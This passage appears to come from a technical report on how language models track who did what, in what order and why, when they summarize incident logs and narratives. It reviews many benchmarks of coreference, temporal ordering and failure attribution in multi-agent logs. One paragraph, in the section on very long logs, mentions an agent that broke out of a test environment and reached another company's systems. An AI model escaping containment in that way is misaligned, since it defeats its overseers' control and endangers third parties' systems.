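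A researcher can ask a model about one mention at a time or have it label the mentions throughout a document. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes the first method as less likely to produce invented content but less accurate overall.

Two of the 2026 entries relied mainly on the same Gemma 3 model and had nearly the same overall score, but they differed on documents in which people and things recur over the longest stretches. On those, one maintained its performance while the other lost about 15 points. How developers divide a long text and carry names forward can evidently matter as much as which model they choose. The same is probably true of a log that names Amara on Monday and refers to her only as "she" or "the network engineer" later in the week.

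### Summarizing one event from several sources

After linking two accounts of an event, a summarizer still has to combine them. In *Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization*, Walden, Kuchmiichuk and colleagues (2025) created a collection called SEAMUS to test this step. A model receives a short Wikipedia passage, a longer article that the passage cites, and a record of who or what fills each role in one event. It must then summarize only that event. The researchers corrected the role records and wrote reference summaries for 1,265 pairs of texts.

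In one pair, the Wikipedia passage describes how the German politician Sigmar Gabriel visited Saudi Arabia in 2015 and asked the authorities to grant the writer Raif Badawi clemency. Badawi's alleged offense, insulting Islam through electronic channels, appears only in the BBC article that the passage cites. Because both texts describe the same request, a good summary of it takes the offense from the article and the other details from either text.

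Combining the texts was much harder than summarizing one of them. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 69.6 out of 100 for including the right people and details when it had only the Wikipedia passage, and 42.7 when it had both texts. The measure requires the same wording as the reference, so a summary that called Raif Badawi "Mr Badawi" would lose credit even though it had the right man. Three human raters were more generous. They scored summaries of 30 events from 1 to 5, and the most common scores were 4 or higher for every model.

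Walden and colleagues also tested what happens when the role records are wrong. They corrupted up to half of the roles by adding a wrong name or detail, deleting a right one, or replacing one with another. They warned GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku that the records might contain errors and told them to check the texts. With a single text and half the roles corrupted, the score for including the right people and details fell by about 11 points for each model. With two texts, it fell by about 5 points for GPT-4o mini and 3 for Claude. The researchers concluded that a model can use a faulty record to find the relevant passage, then use that passage to correct the record.

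Their two measures of faithfulness gave different results. By one measure, the share of supported facts in the two-text summaries hardly changed. By the other, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 88.5 to 74.5 when only a tenth of the roles were corrupted, then rose to 80.9 when half were. The warning about errors was added to the prompt at the same point as the corruption, so the change in prompt may have caused some of the drop. This experiment doesn't establish that giving a summarizer the source as well as the event table will protect it from a wrong name in the table, though providing both still looks sensible.

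Of these studies, SEAMUS comes closest to testing how linking errors affect summaries, but it doesn't test this directly. People had already matched each pair of texts to one event, and the researchers corrupted roles rather than links between mentions. The coreference benchmarks cover how mentions are grouped but don't include summaries written from those groups. A direct test would give a summarizer the same source three times, once with the mentions grouped correctly, once with some wrongly merged and once with some wrongly split, and count the swapped actors and duplicated events in each summary.

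## Putting events in the order in which they happened

A model may link every mention to the right person or thing and still write, "The payment server failed on Tuesday, and Ben restarted it." Most readers would think Ben restarted the server because it failed. In the source, he restarted it half an hour before it failed. The summary keeps both events but omits the cues to their order.

Narration order is the order in which a text describes events. Readers assume that the events happened in that order unless a tense, a date or a word such as "earlier" shows otherwise. The server source describes its four main events in the order failure, restart, firewall change, repair, although the first three happened in the reverse order. Four events make six pairs, and the table shows what happens if a reader or a model relies only on narration order.

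| Pair | Told first | Happened first | Narration order correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure and restart | failure | restart | no |
| failure and firewall change | failure | firewall change | no |
| restart and firewall change | restart | firewall change | no |
| failure and repair | failure | failure | yes |
| restart and repair | restart | restart | yes |
| firewall change and repair | firewall change | firewall change | yes |

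Narration order puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order, so it does no better here than chance. Kendall's tau, a common measure, is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total. It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a complete reversal and 0 here. The three wrong pairs are the ones that matter for blame, because they cover everything that happened up to the failure.

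### Events that take time

Most events last for a while, although clock times make them look like points. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen defined 13 relations that cover every possible arrangement of two time intervals. Three of them are enough to show the idea.

| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends before Y starts, with a gap between them | Amara's edit to the rule came before the outage |
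| X overlaps Y | X starts first and ends partway through Y | The faulty rule was in force from Monday until partway through the outage |
| X during Y | X starts after Y starts and ends before Y ends | Chen worked on the rule during the outage |

"Overlaps" is narrower here than in everyday English, since it excludes cases in which one event lies wholly inside the other. The converses of the three relations are after, overlapped by, and contains. Three more relations describe intervals that share an endpoint: meets (one ends exactly when the other starts), starts (they begin together) and finishes (they end together). These also have converses, and the last relation is "equals".

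A text often omits details a reader needs to choose among these relations. The examples for "overlaps" and "during" assume that Chen began after the failure and that service took a moment to return after she undid the change. The source doesn't show whether service returned at once, but if it did, her work and the outage ended together, and the right relation is "finishes" instead of "during".

### What earlier tests asked

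A text with many events has far more pairs of events than people can comfortably label, so researchers have usually simplified the task. TimeBank-Dense, from 2014, covers more of the relations in each text than earlier collections did, but still only some of them. MATRES, from 2018, compares only when events start, which raises agreement among annotators, as Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Start times show that Ben's restart came before the failure, but not whether the faulty rule was still in force when the server went down.

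Annotators need careful rules even to decide which event started first. The annotation guide in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) places a reported event before the report, even when the reporting verb comes first in the text, and tells annotators not to guess the order of events from the order of narration. An annotator following it would put the failure before the review that traced it, but would mark the order of the review and Chen's repair as too hard to tell.

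Test of Time (2025) consists of artificial questions, which are harder for a model to answer from memory but leave out much of the work of reading ordinary prose. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, also criticize it for scoring only final answers, so a lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning.

### A test on 360 narratives

Sakhawat and colleagues tried to avoid these simplifications. They wrote 360 English narratives, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, and labeled every pair of events with one of Allen's 13 relations. The median passage has 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so readers have to rely mostly on tense and phrases such as "twelve days later". In one passage, readers learn late that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", and they have to place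 this before an interview described much earlier in the text.

Each model received a passage with a list of its events and had to return a complete relation matrix, a grid with one row and one column per event. Each cell holds a symbol for the relation between two events, so 17 events require 17 rows of 17 symbols, including a dash wherever an event is paired with itself. Every pair of different events appears twice, once in each order. The researchers scored one half of the grid and used the other half to look for contradictions.

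Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because 60.7% of the pairs have the relation "before". A program that always answers "before" has an accuracy of 0.607 without reading anything. The researchers therefore relied mainly on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. The "always before" program has an F1 of 0.755 for "before" and zero for the other 12 relations, so its macro-F1 is 0.755 / 13, or 0.058.

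| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy on all pairs | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.753 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.481 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 |

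The best model, DeepSeek, was right on fewer than half of all pairs, well below the program that answers without reading the text. But missing answers counted as wrong, and DeepSeek gave usable answers for only 60% of pairs. It was right on 75.3% of those, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before".

Most of the missing answers came from rows with too many or too few symbols. The researchers couldn't tell which symbol in such a row belonged to which event, so they discarded the whole row. This happened to 18.3% of DeepSeek's rows, and more than three-quarters of those were off by exactly one symbol. Long rows were the main problem. In passages with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini each answered at least 96.8% of the pairs. In the 33 passages with more than 40 events, which contain 39.5% of all the pairs in the test, they answered between 10% and 34%.

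The researchers later wrote a less strict program that kept any symbol in a faulty row if its position was certain, then filled some gaps from the other half of the grid. DeepSeek's share of answered pairs rose to 83.6%, its macro-F1 to 0.301, and its accuracy to about the level of "always before". Much of the original low score was therefore due to how the researchers asked for and processed the answers.

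### Overlaps and flashbacks

DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before" and about 0.4 for "during" and its converse, but no model scored above 0.07 for "overlaps" or its converse. The scores for these last two relations are uncertain because they make up only 2.5% of the pairs. DeepSeek labeled 24% of the overlaps as "before". In the server case, this mistake would imply that the faulty rule was gone before the outage began, which would make the rule look harmless.

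The models also had trouble with flashbacks, where the passage tells the later event first. These made up about 24% of the pairs related by "before" or "after". Each model also received a list of events, which usually followed the order of the passage, so in a flashback both the passage and the list often put the later event first. When both did, DeepSeek was right on 74% of the pairs it answered, compared with 91% to 92% when only one or neither did. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell to 71% when both did. Gemini's accuracy was 38% or lower whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the passage.

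A planned statistical test found no significant effect of reversed narration. The researchers explain that the test could not have detected one, because it controlled for the correct relation, which on these pairs is the same as the order of the list. A second, unplanned analysis found the expected drop for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen when both clues misled. For GPT-6-Luna, the effect could have been due to chance.

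A person or model that builds an event table by working through a source from top to bottom will list the events in narration order. If another model then has to date them, each flashback will be out of order in both the source and the table.

### Consistent but wrong

A model's answers about the order of events can contradict each other. To be consistent, a model that puts the restart before the failure must also put the failure after the restart. If it puts the firewall change before the restart, it must also put that change before the failure. Checking for contradictions requires no answer key, but Sakhawat and colleagues found that it reveals little about whether the answers are right. DeepSeek contradicted itself on only 0.3% of the pairs that it answered in both directions, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

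In the server example, a model that always treats the order of narration as the order of events gives answers that are fully consistent with each other, but half of them are wrong.

The researchers also had software adjust each grid to the closest consistent one it could find. Accuracy on all pairs rose by 6 to 14 points for the four models with a usable number of answers, but nearly all the gain came from filling blanks. Writing "before" in every blank worked better, raising DeepSeek's accuracy to 0.702, compared with 0.591 for the software.

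Another analysis suggests that the main difficulty is reading. A model fails to combine facts if it knows that the firewall change came before the restart and that the restart came before the failure, but still puts the failure before the change. For events two or more sentences apart, such failures made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and an even smaller share of the other models' errors. Usually the model had not worked out the relations it needed to combine. However, the analysis counted blanks as errors, and a discarded row removes many neighboring answers at once, so the analysis may understate how often models fail to combine facts.

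The study has other limits. The models were mostly small or cheap, and none was a developer's flagship. The experiment cost less than $9, and each model had one prompt and one attempt per passage. In 32 passages, the answer key's labels contradict one another, always through a misuse of "meets", but leaving out those passages did not change the ranking of the models. The researchers had not yet measured how well human annotators agree.

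### Reasoning models on easier tasks

Stronger models do very well when the source gives full dates. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to order four events from a Chinese court case. GPT-5.4 answered 98.4% of 500 questions correctly without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% without reasoning and 98.2% with it. But the models had fewer chances to go wrong than in a story with flashbacks, because the events had calendar dates at least a day apart and court judgments generally recount events in chronological order.

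Reasoning also made a large difference when models had to sort events they already knew. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, first checked that GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, could give the year of each twentieth-century event. They then gave it lists of these events to sort, each in random order. It sorted every list of two correctly, but only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the lists of 20. Even so, it put most pairs in the right order. In lists of 20, about 12 of the 190 pairs were wrong on average (Kendall's tau of 0.87).

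On a similar task, sorting U.S. presidents, GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes, even on a list of 43. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a perfect score when it could reason first. GPT-4.1 misplaced presidents, left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, and added names that were not on the list in 64. A summarizer that reorders the events of a long incident could likewise drop one. These tests drew on stored knowledge, however, so they don't show how well a model reads time cues in an unfamiliar source.

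A model may know when events happened but not use the dates to put them in order. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that several older models could often date well-known events but did little better than chance when asked which of two came first.

Zhou and colleagues used a task that required almost no reading comprehension. They stated Allen relations outright, as in "A after B", and asked yes-or-no questions about pairs whose relation followed from the others. At the hardest level, with 16 events and about 60 stated relations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a correct answer with entirely valid steps 75.5% of the time. In another 22% of cases, its answer was correct but at least one step was faulty. Its final answers were therefore correct about 97% of the time, though a model can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned validly in only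 60.5% of cases at this level, mainly because it often reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning.

### Several accounts of the same years

Events with several witnesses are harder to put in order, because one account may give a date that another lacks. *AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with modern Chinese translations of three chapters of the *Shiji*, a history of ancient China. The chapters follow three men, Liu Bang, Xiang Yu and Xiao He, through many of the same events, with frequent flashbacks. The task was to give the range of months that each of 244 sentences describes. The score is the number of months shared by the answer and the correct range, divided by the number of months in at least one of them.

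A model given the whole task in one prompt scored 17.1%, people working without AI scored 81.3%, and a system that divided the work among nine specialized AI agents scored 86.2%. Some of the agents marked flashbacks and put groups of sentences in chronological order. Another checked that two chapters described the same event before the system used a date from one to narrow the possible dates in the other. The researchers repeated the test with five models, and the system scored far higher than the single prompt with each one. It averaged 90.7% with Claude Opus 5 and 86.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

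Other results from the same study weaken the gap as evidence that models can't untangle several timelines in one go. With a single prompt, the five models scored only 4% to 12% on the easiest passages, compared with 27% to 35% on passages where the order was ambiguous. If order were the main difficulty, the models should have scored higher on the easy passages. The system of agents also had tables for converting the reigns of emperors into the study's own calendar. A model given a single prompt without those tables could put events in the right order and still give the wrong months.

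The researchers also tested the separate skills with 48 short questions. A model prompted directly answered 68.8% correctly, and people answered 64.6%. On questions about time within a chapter, the model scored 75% both with direct prompts and with prompts based on the system's intermediate steps. The prompts based on intermediate steps improved its score on matching events across chapters by only two questions out of 12.

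In *NEST* (2026), a test on long videos, five of seven models failed to identify a single flashback relation correctly. These were open video models, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model handles text. The most relevant test for summaries would give a flagship model of late 2026 an unfamiliar text with flashbacks and score only the order of events, but none of these studies did that.

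### Which abilities a summary needs

The scores in these studies mix three abilities: reading time cues, keeping many relations consistent, and writing a long structured answer. Reading time cues matters most for a summary. If a model misses the cues that put Ben's restart before the failure, checking for contradictions later is unlikely to help.

Explicit dates make events easier to order. In Wang and Dong's *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026), models had to find dates that satisfied several clues. GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles when it had to recall the dates of events mentioned in some clues, and 84.7% when the puzzles gave those dates. Partial dates may help less. In the 360 narratives, DeepSeek was no more accurate on pairs of events whose sentences both contained a calendar expression, nearly always a weekday, a month or a clock time, than on other pairs.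 "Tuesday at 09:10" is clear in a report about one day, but in a log that covers three weeks it could mean any of three Tuesdays.

Keeping the relations between events consistent matters less, because a summary usually reports only a handful of events and a single chronological list can't contradict itself, though it can still be wrong. The ability to write a long structured answer hardly matters unless the user asks for the order of every pair of events. For 17 events, a model would have to judge 136 pairs, while a table of events needs only 17 entries, one time for each event.

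Ordinary software can then sort the rows by time. In *Narrative Consolidation* (2025), a study of merging several accounts into one narrative, every system that worked from an ordered list of events had a Kendall's tau of 1, which the list guaranteed. A method that chose sentences by similarity, without a timeline, scored 0.32. Sorting can't correct a wrong time in the table, and some events have no stated time. For those, the table should record what the source supports, such as "before the failure". The entries most worth checking by hand are events that happened early but appear late in the source. In the server incident, these are Ben's restart and Amara's change.

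## Tracing causes and responsibility

A summary can put events in the right order and still mislead the reader about causes. For example, "After Ben restarted the payment server, it failed" can imply that the restart caused the failure when it didn't.

### Stated and implied causes

A summary can state a cause with words such as "because", "caused" or "led to", or imply one by putting two events next to each other without stating a connection.

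| Wording | What the words assert | What many readers will infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben's restart caused the failure." | the restart caused the failure | nothing further |
| "After Ben restarted the server, it failed." | the restart came first | the restart caused the failure |
| "Ben restarted the server, then it failed." | the restart came first | the restart caused the failure |
| "Ben restarted the server. It failed." | both events happened | the restart came first and caused the failure |

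A reader can tell the two apart by adding "but the restart had nothing to do with it" to each sentence. The first sentence then contradicts itself, while the other three remain consistent because they don't assert a causal link.

"Following" and "in the wake of" work like "after". Some verbs state a cause without a linking word, as in "Ben crashed the server". A summary can also turn an implied cause into a stated one, for example by rewriting "Chen undid the change and service returned" as "Chen restored service". That inference is fairly safe, but it would be less so if two people had been working on the server at once.

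A summary can best prevent a wrong inference by stating the cause that the source gives. "The server failed half an hour after Ben restarted it, and the review traced the failure to a firewall rule" keeps the order of events but gives the reader a better explanation than the restart. If the source gives no cause, the summary can say that the cause is unknown.

### Order as a cue to cause

Language models can also mistake order for cause. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on sentences that gave only the order of invented events. The events had names like "event12", so the models could not rely on facts from earlier training. The researchers then checked whether a model rated it most likely that X caused Y, that Y caused X, or that neither caused the other.

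When the training sentences always mentioned the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), the smallest model favored X as the cause for 92.6% of pairs if the test wording also put X first ("X causes Y"), but for 1.9% if it put Y first ("Y is caused by X"). When the training sentences always mentioned the later event first ("Y followed X"), the figures were 0% and 100% respectively. The model had learned only which name came first, not anything about causes. The largest model, with ten times as many parameters, had the same problem.

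Mixing the two kinds of sentence in training reduced this error but exposed the post hoc fallacy, in which a model concludes from "X preceded Y" that X caused Y. The models made this mistake more often than they would have by guessing, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones. Training on explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others made it less common.

The models also had trouble with sentences of the form "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", a kind of reasoning common in incident reviews. After training on such sentences, the smallest model picked the right cause for 28.7% of pairs, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the larger models did no better than chance.

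These results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the models had to learn the sentences in training, whereas a model that writes a summary has the source in its input.

### Narratives told forward and in reverse

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on the more relevant case, in which the model reads the text before answering. Each narrative followed a chain of events in which each event caused the next. A language model wrote a sentence or so for each link. The forward version began with the first link and the reverse version with the last. For a chain running from an art exhibition to a wine tasting to a charity fundraiser, the reverse version first explains that the tasting made the fundraiser possible, then that the exhibition led to the tasting.

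The sentences stated each cause outright, so a reader needed no outside knowledge. Researchers who had not seen the chains correctly reconstructed 98 of 100 narratives sampled from the full set of about 2,500.

The team asked about pairs of events in five ways:

1. **Direct question:** did A cause B, directly or indirectly?
2. **Reasoning first:** the same question, with an instruction to think step by step.
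3. **Examples first:** the same question after several worked examples, one of them told in reverse.
4. **Graph only:** the model arranged all the events in a causal graph, here a single chain, and the researchers read the answer off the graph.
5. **Graph and narrative:** the model received its own graph along with the narrative and answered the question.

GPT-4o did very well on forward narratives when asked in any of the first three ways. Its accuracy fell on reverse narratives, and fell further as the chains grew longer. The model often treated the event mentioned first as the cause, and neither reasoning nor examples helped much.

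Reading the answer off the graph worked as well for reverse narratives as for forward ones. GPT-4o's direct answers often conflicted with the graph it had drawn from the same text. When Yamin and colleagues gave it the graph and the narrative together, the gain on reverse narratives disappeared entirely. They suggest that drawing the graph forces the model to work through the text, and that showing the narrative again lets it return to the shortcut.

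### When stored knowledge overrides the text

The second shortcut was to answer from stored knowledge. In one narrative, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. A model that follows the text should say that the job led to her happiness, but general knowledge suggests that it didn't.

To test this on real causal claims, the researchers built chains from CauseNet, a database of causes and effects collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. They compared 100 narratives containing links the model classified as atypical with 100 without any. All the narratives presented events in forward order, so that the order would not mislead the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

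| Model and text | Direct question, no conflict | Direct question, conflict | Reasoning first, conflict | Graph only, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sentences written by a model | 99.8 | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, sentences from the web | 90.9 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentences written by a model | 88.4 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentences from the web | 81.6 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

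In the conflict cases, the chain links the two events, so the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o answered no in nearly half of the conflict cases whose sentences came from the web.

Some of those denials may have been reasonable. The researchers joined sentences from unrelated pages, and the results don't always form one story. In a chain from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger, the rejection is a lender turning down a loan application, but the anger is that of a "serial bully", so a careful reader could well deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger.

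The graph method also had an advantage in the CauseNet tests because the instructions required a single chain containing every event. The model had to decide only the order of the events, whereas a direct question also let it answer that there was no link. When the team used more complex structures, in which one event had several effects or several causes, drawing a graph no longer helped noticeably on the CauseNet narratives.

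This objection does not explain why the gain disappeared when the narrative was included again. The instructions in that test stated that each event in the list caused every later one, which gave the model the answer, but it still did no better on reverse narratives than without the list. This result matters to anyone who plans to write from an event table, because a summarizer nearly always has the source text too.

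In the server incident, the two shortcuts would lead to different mistakes, and both would miss the firewall rule. The source mentions the failure first, so a model that relied on order could infer that the failure caused the restart and that Ben was responding to it. One that relied on stored knowledge could infer that the restart caused the failure, since restarts often go wrong.

### Finding the mistake in a log of AI agents

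Yamin and colleagues tested only models from 2024. Researchers have since tested newer models on a harder causal problem. A team of AI agents works on a task, with one agent planning, another browsing the web and another writing code, and their final answer is wrong. The model being tested reads the log and has to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. The server source includes the findings of a review, but a log like this does not, so a model that names a culprit in its summary is making its own diagnosis.

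*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. It has 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer real-world questions. Software assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

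The benchmark calls an agent's mistake at a given step decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failed run into a success. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the answer. Three experts applied the definition by judgment. They spent 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on Who&When. The table combines its results with Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, which had the correct answer to each task. Figures are percentages of logs.

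| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
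| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The newer models are far better at naming the step, but on long logs even the best is wrong about 60% of the time. The differences among them mean little because the percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long logs, in which each log counts for 3.6 percentage points.

### Why the step is harder to name

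Identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step, partly because an agent may act ten times in a log, and choosing any of those ten steps gives the right agent.

GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it had the whole log, and usually best at naming the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. With the whole log, it named a step within five of the right one in 43% of the long logs, but that 11-step window covers more than a third of an average long log.

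An early mistake may also show no effect until much later. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems. For Magentic-One, the judging model found the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The other two systems showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that Magentic-One often explores and replans at length before a bad early decision causes a visible problem. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) adds that later steps can partly compensate for a mistake, which hides it.

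Logs may also lack the information needed to assign blame. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. In their own collection, adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 66%, and in identifying the responsible step from 17% to 30%. If an agent reports a wrong figure, its inputs show whether it made the mistake or repeated a figure from another agent.

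### Very long logs

Real incidents can produce far longer logs than these. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2026 security incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators worked through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

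Raj and colleagues found that models tend to settle early on a plausible cause and leave much of a long log unread. They had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the first consequential error in 50 failed runs, whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Its F1 score was 0.47 after one attempt. Prompting it three more times to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence raised the score to 0.61, while asking it to reconsider raised it only to 0.48. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.36 to 0.57 with either kind of prompt, so the instruction to search does not always explain the improvement.

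Finding the exact passage was even harder. In 33 logs from research agents, Opus 4.8 located the earliest harmful passage 9% of the time at first and 15% after the extra prompts. The same prompts made both models less accurate on the short Who&When logs, which the model had usually read in full already, so prompting a model to look again is useful only if it hasn't read everything.

Other methods make the model work out how the steps depend on one another before it assigns blame. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of these dependencies, then checks whether an error began at a given step or came from an earlier one. *FALAT* (2026), which also traces dependencies, reports 46.0% accuracy in identifying the faulty step on short Who&When logs and 29.1% on long ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 when asked directly. On another set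 of long runs, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named the right step 2% to 4% of the time in a single pass, but 28% to 31% with a structured analysis. As in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, making the causal links explicit seems to help, though these systems also add other processing that could explain some of the gain.

### When several acts were each necessary

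All these scores depend on each failure having one decisive mistake. Suppose that Amara's firewall rule caused a failure, but took effect only when Ben restarted the server. Undoing either act would have prevented the failure, so we cannot identify the decisive one by asking what would have happened without each.

Who&When would blame Amara, for two reasons. She acted first, and Ben's routine restart would not count as a mistake, so it would never be a candidate for the cause. Ruling out the restart depends on what Ben should have done, which the log may not show. Choosing the earliest error is a convention, but researchers still use it. *ReCast* (2026) also takes the earliest decisive error as the single root cause.

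Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the second. By this rule, if Ben's duties included checking for pending changes before a restart, the blame would move from Amara to him. Two benchmarks could therefore have opposite answers for the same log, and a model's answer could be correct on only one of them.

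A different problem arises when either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own. Suppose a full disk would have brought the server down at 09:40 even without the firewall rule. Correcting only one fault would not have kept the server up, so neither meets the test for a decisive mistake. *DCFA* (2026) handles joint causes by choosing the error whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if failure comes in degrees, but if the server is either up or down, the two faults tie.

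The test also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' definition adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would repair every later mistake too, so the first mistake in a run would nearly always count as decisive. *ReCast* instead defines the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step, so later agents can make new mistakes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a repair would have worked, without rerunning the system. When several repairs would each have worked, preset rules favor the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on.

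Experts also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and only one expert marked each of another 56.1%. In one example from the paper, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first considers starting with code a mistake, while another analyst accepts it as reasonable.

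In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single right answer make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times and scored how well its combined ranking of steps matched the experts' votes, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The models' rankings clearly agree in part with the experts' judgments. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement among them may reflect how strict they were rather than which mistake they considered the worst. A model that scores 0.44 on long logs could also still be making many real errors there.

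The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers, who usually trace a failure to one agent and one step, could extend this to several agents or a whole causal chain. A summary can already do this in a sentence: "The server failed because Amara had changed a firewall rule on Monday and Ben's restart put it into effect." If the source supports both links, this sentence reports the causes without assigning blame. If the source does assign responsibility, the summary should say who assigned it, as in "The review traced the failure to Amara's change."

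## Writing from an event table and checking the result

To report causes and responsibility correctly, a summarizer often has to combine facts from distant parts of the source. Collecting those facts in an event table first makes them easier to combine and to check. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the event table, copying into each row the passage of the source that supports it.
2. Write the summary from the table.
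3. Split the summary into single claims.
4. Check the actor, act, time and cause in each claim against the source.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and on news, court cases and fiction rather than incident reports.

### One pass, merged chunks or a table

The simplest alternative to a table is to give a model the whole source and ask for a summary in one pass. In *NTS-CoT*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model summarize 1,500 news articles, and volunteers found that 28.6% of the summaries made claims that the article contradicted or did not contain. Of 300 summaries that combined several reports about one date, 23.7% left out important information.

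If a source is too long for one pass, a user can have the model summarize it in chunks and merge the summaries in stages. Llama 2 confused characters in short stories when it used this method. A wrong name in a chunk summary tends to survive merging because the merging model no longer has the passage that would correct it. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tried to prevent this by including source passages in every merge. They tested Llama 3.1 models on 151 court cases and 194 novels, which averaged about 156,000 and 133,000 tokens. On automatic measures of faithfulness and quality, a version with source passages nearly always scored higher than both plain merging and a single pass.

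That test put the single pass at a disadvantage. Llama 3.1 can read at most 128,000 tokens, and the average document was longer than that, so the researchers cut off the end of any document over the limit.

In one table-first method, Lyu and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3 8B, answer five questions about each article: what happened, who was involved, where, when, and with what result. The model then wrote its summary from the answers and the article. Human raters judged the new system's summaries more faithful than an earlier system's in 67.74% of comparisons and more complete in 54.38%. The new system also chose dates and combined reports differently, so the five questions may account for only part of the improvement.

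A plan can also prevent omissions. *CoPERLex* (2025), a study of legal case summaries, reports that summaries written without a plan left out key acts such as the filing of the lawsuit. Listing the people and dates beforehand reduced invented details, but a list of events also records what each person did. A user can edit that list before the model writes the summary.

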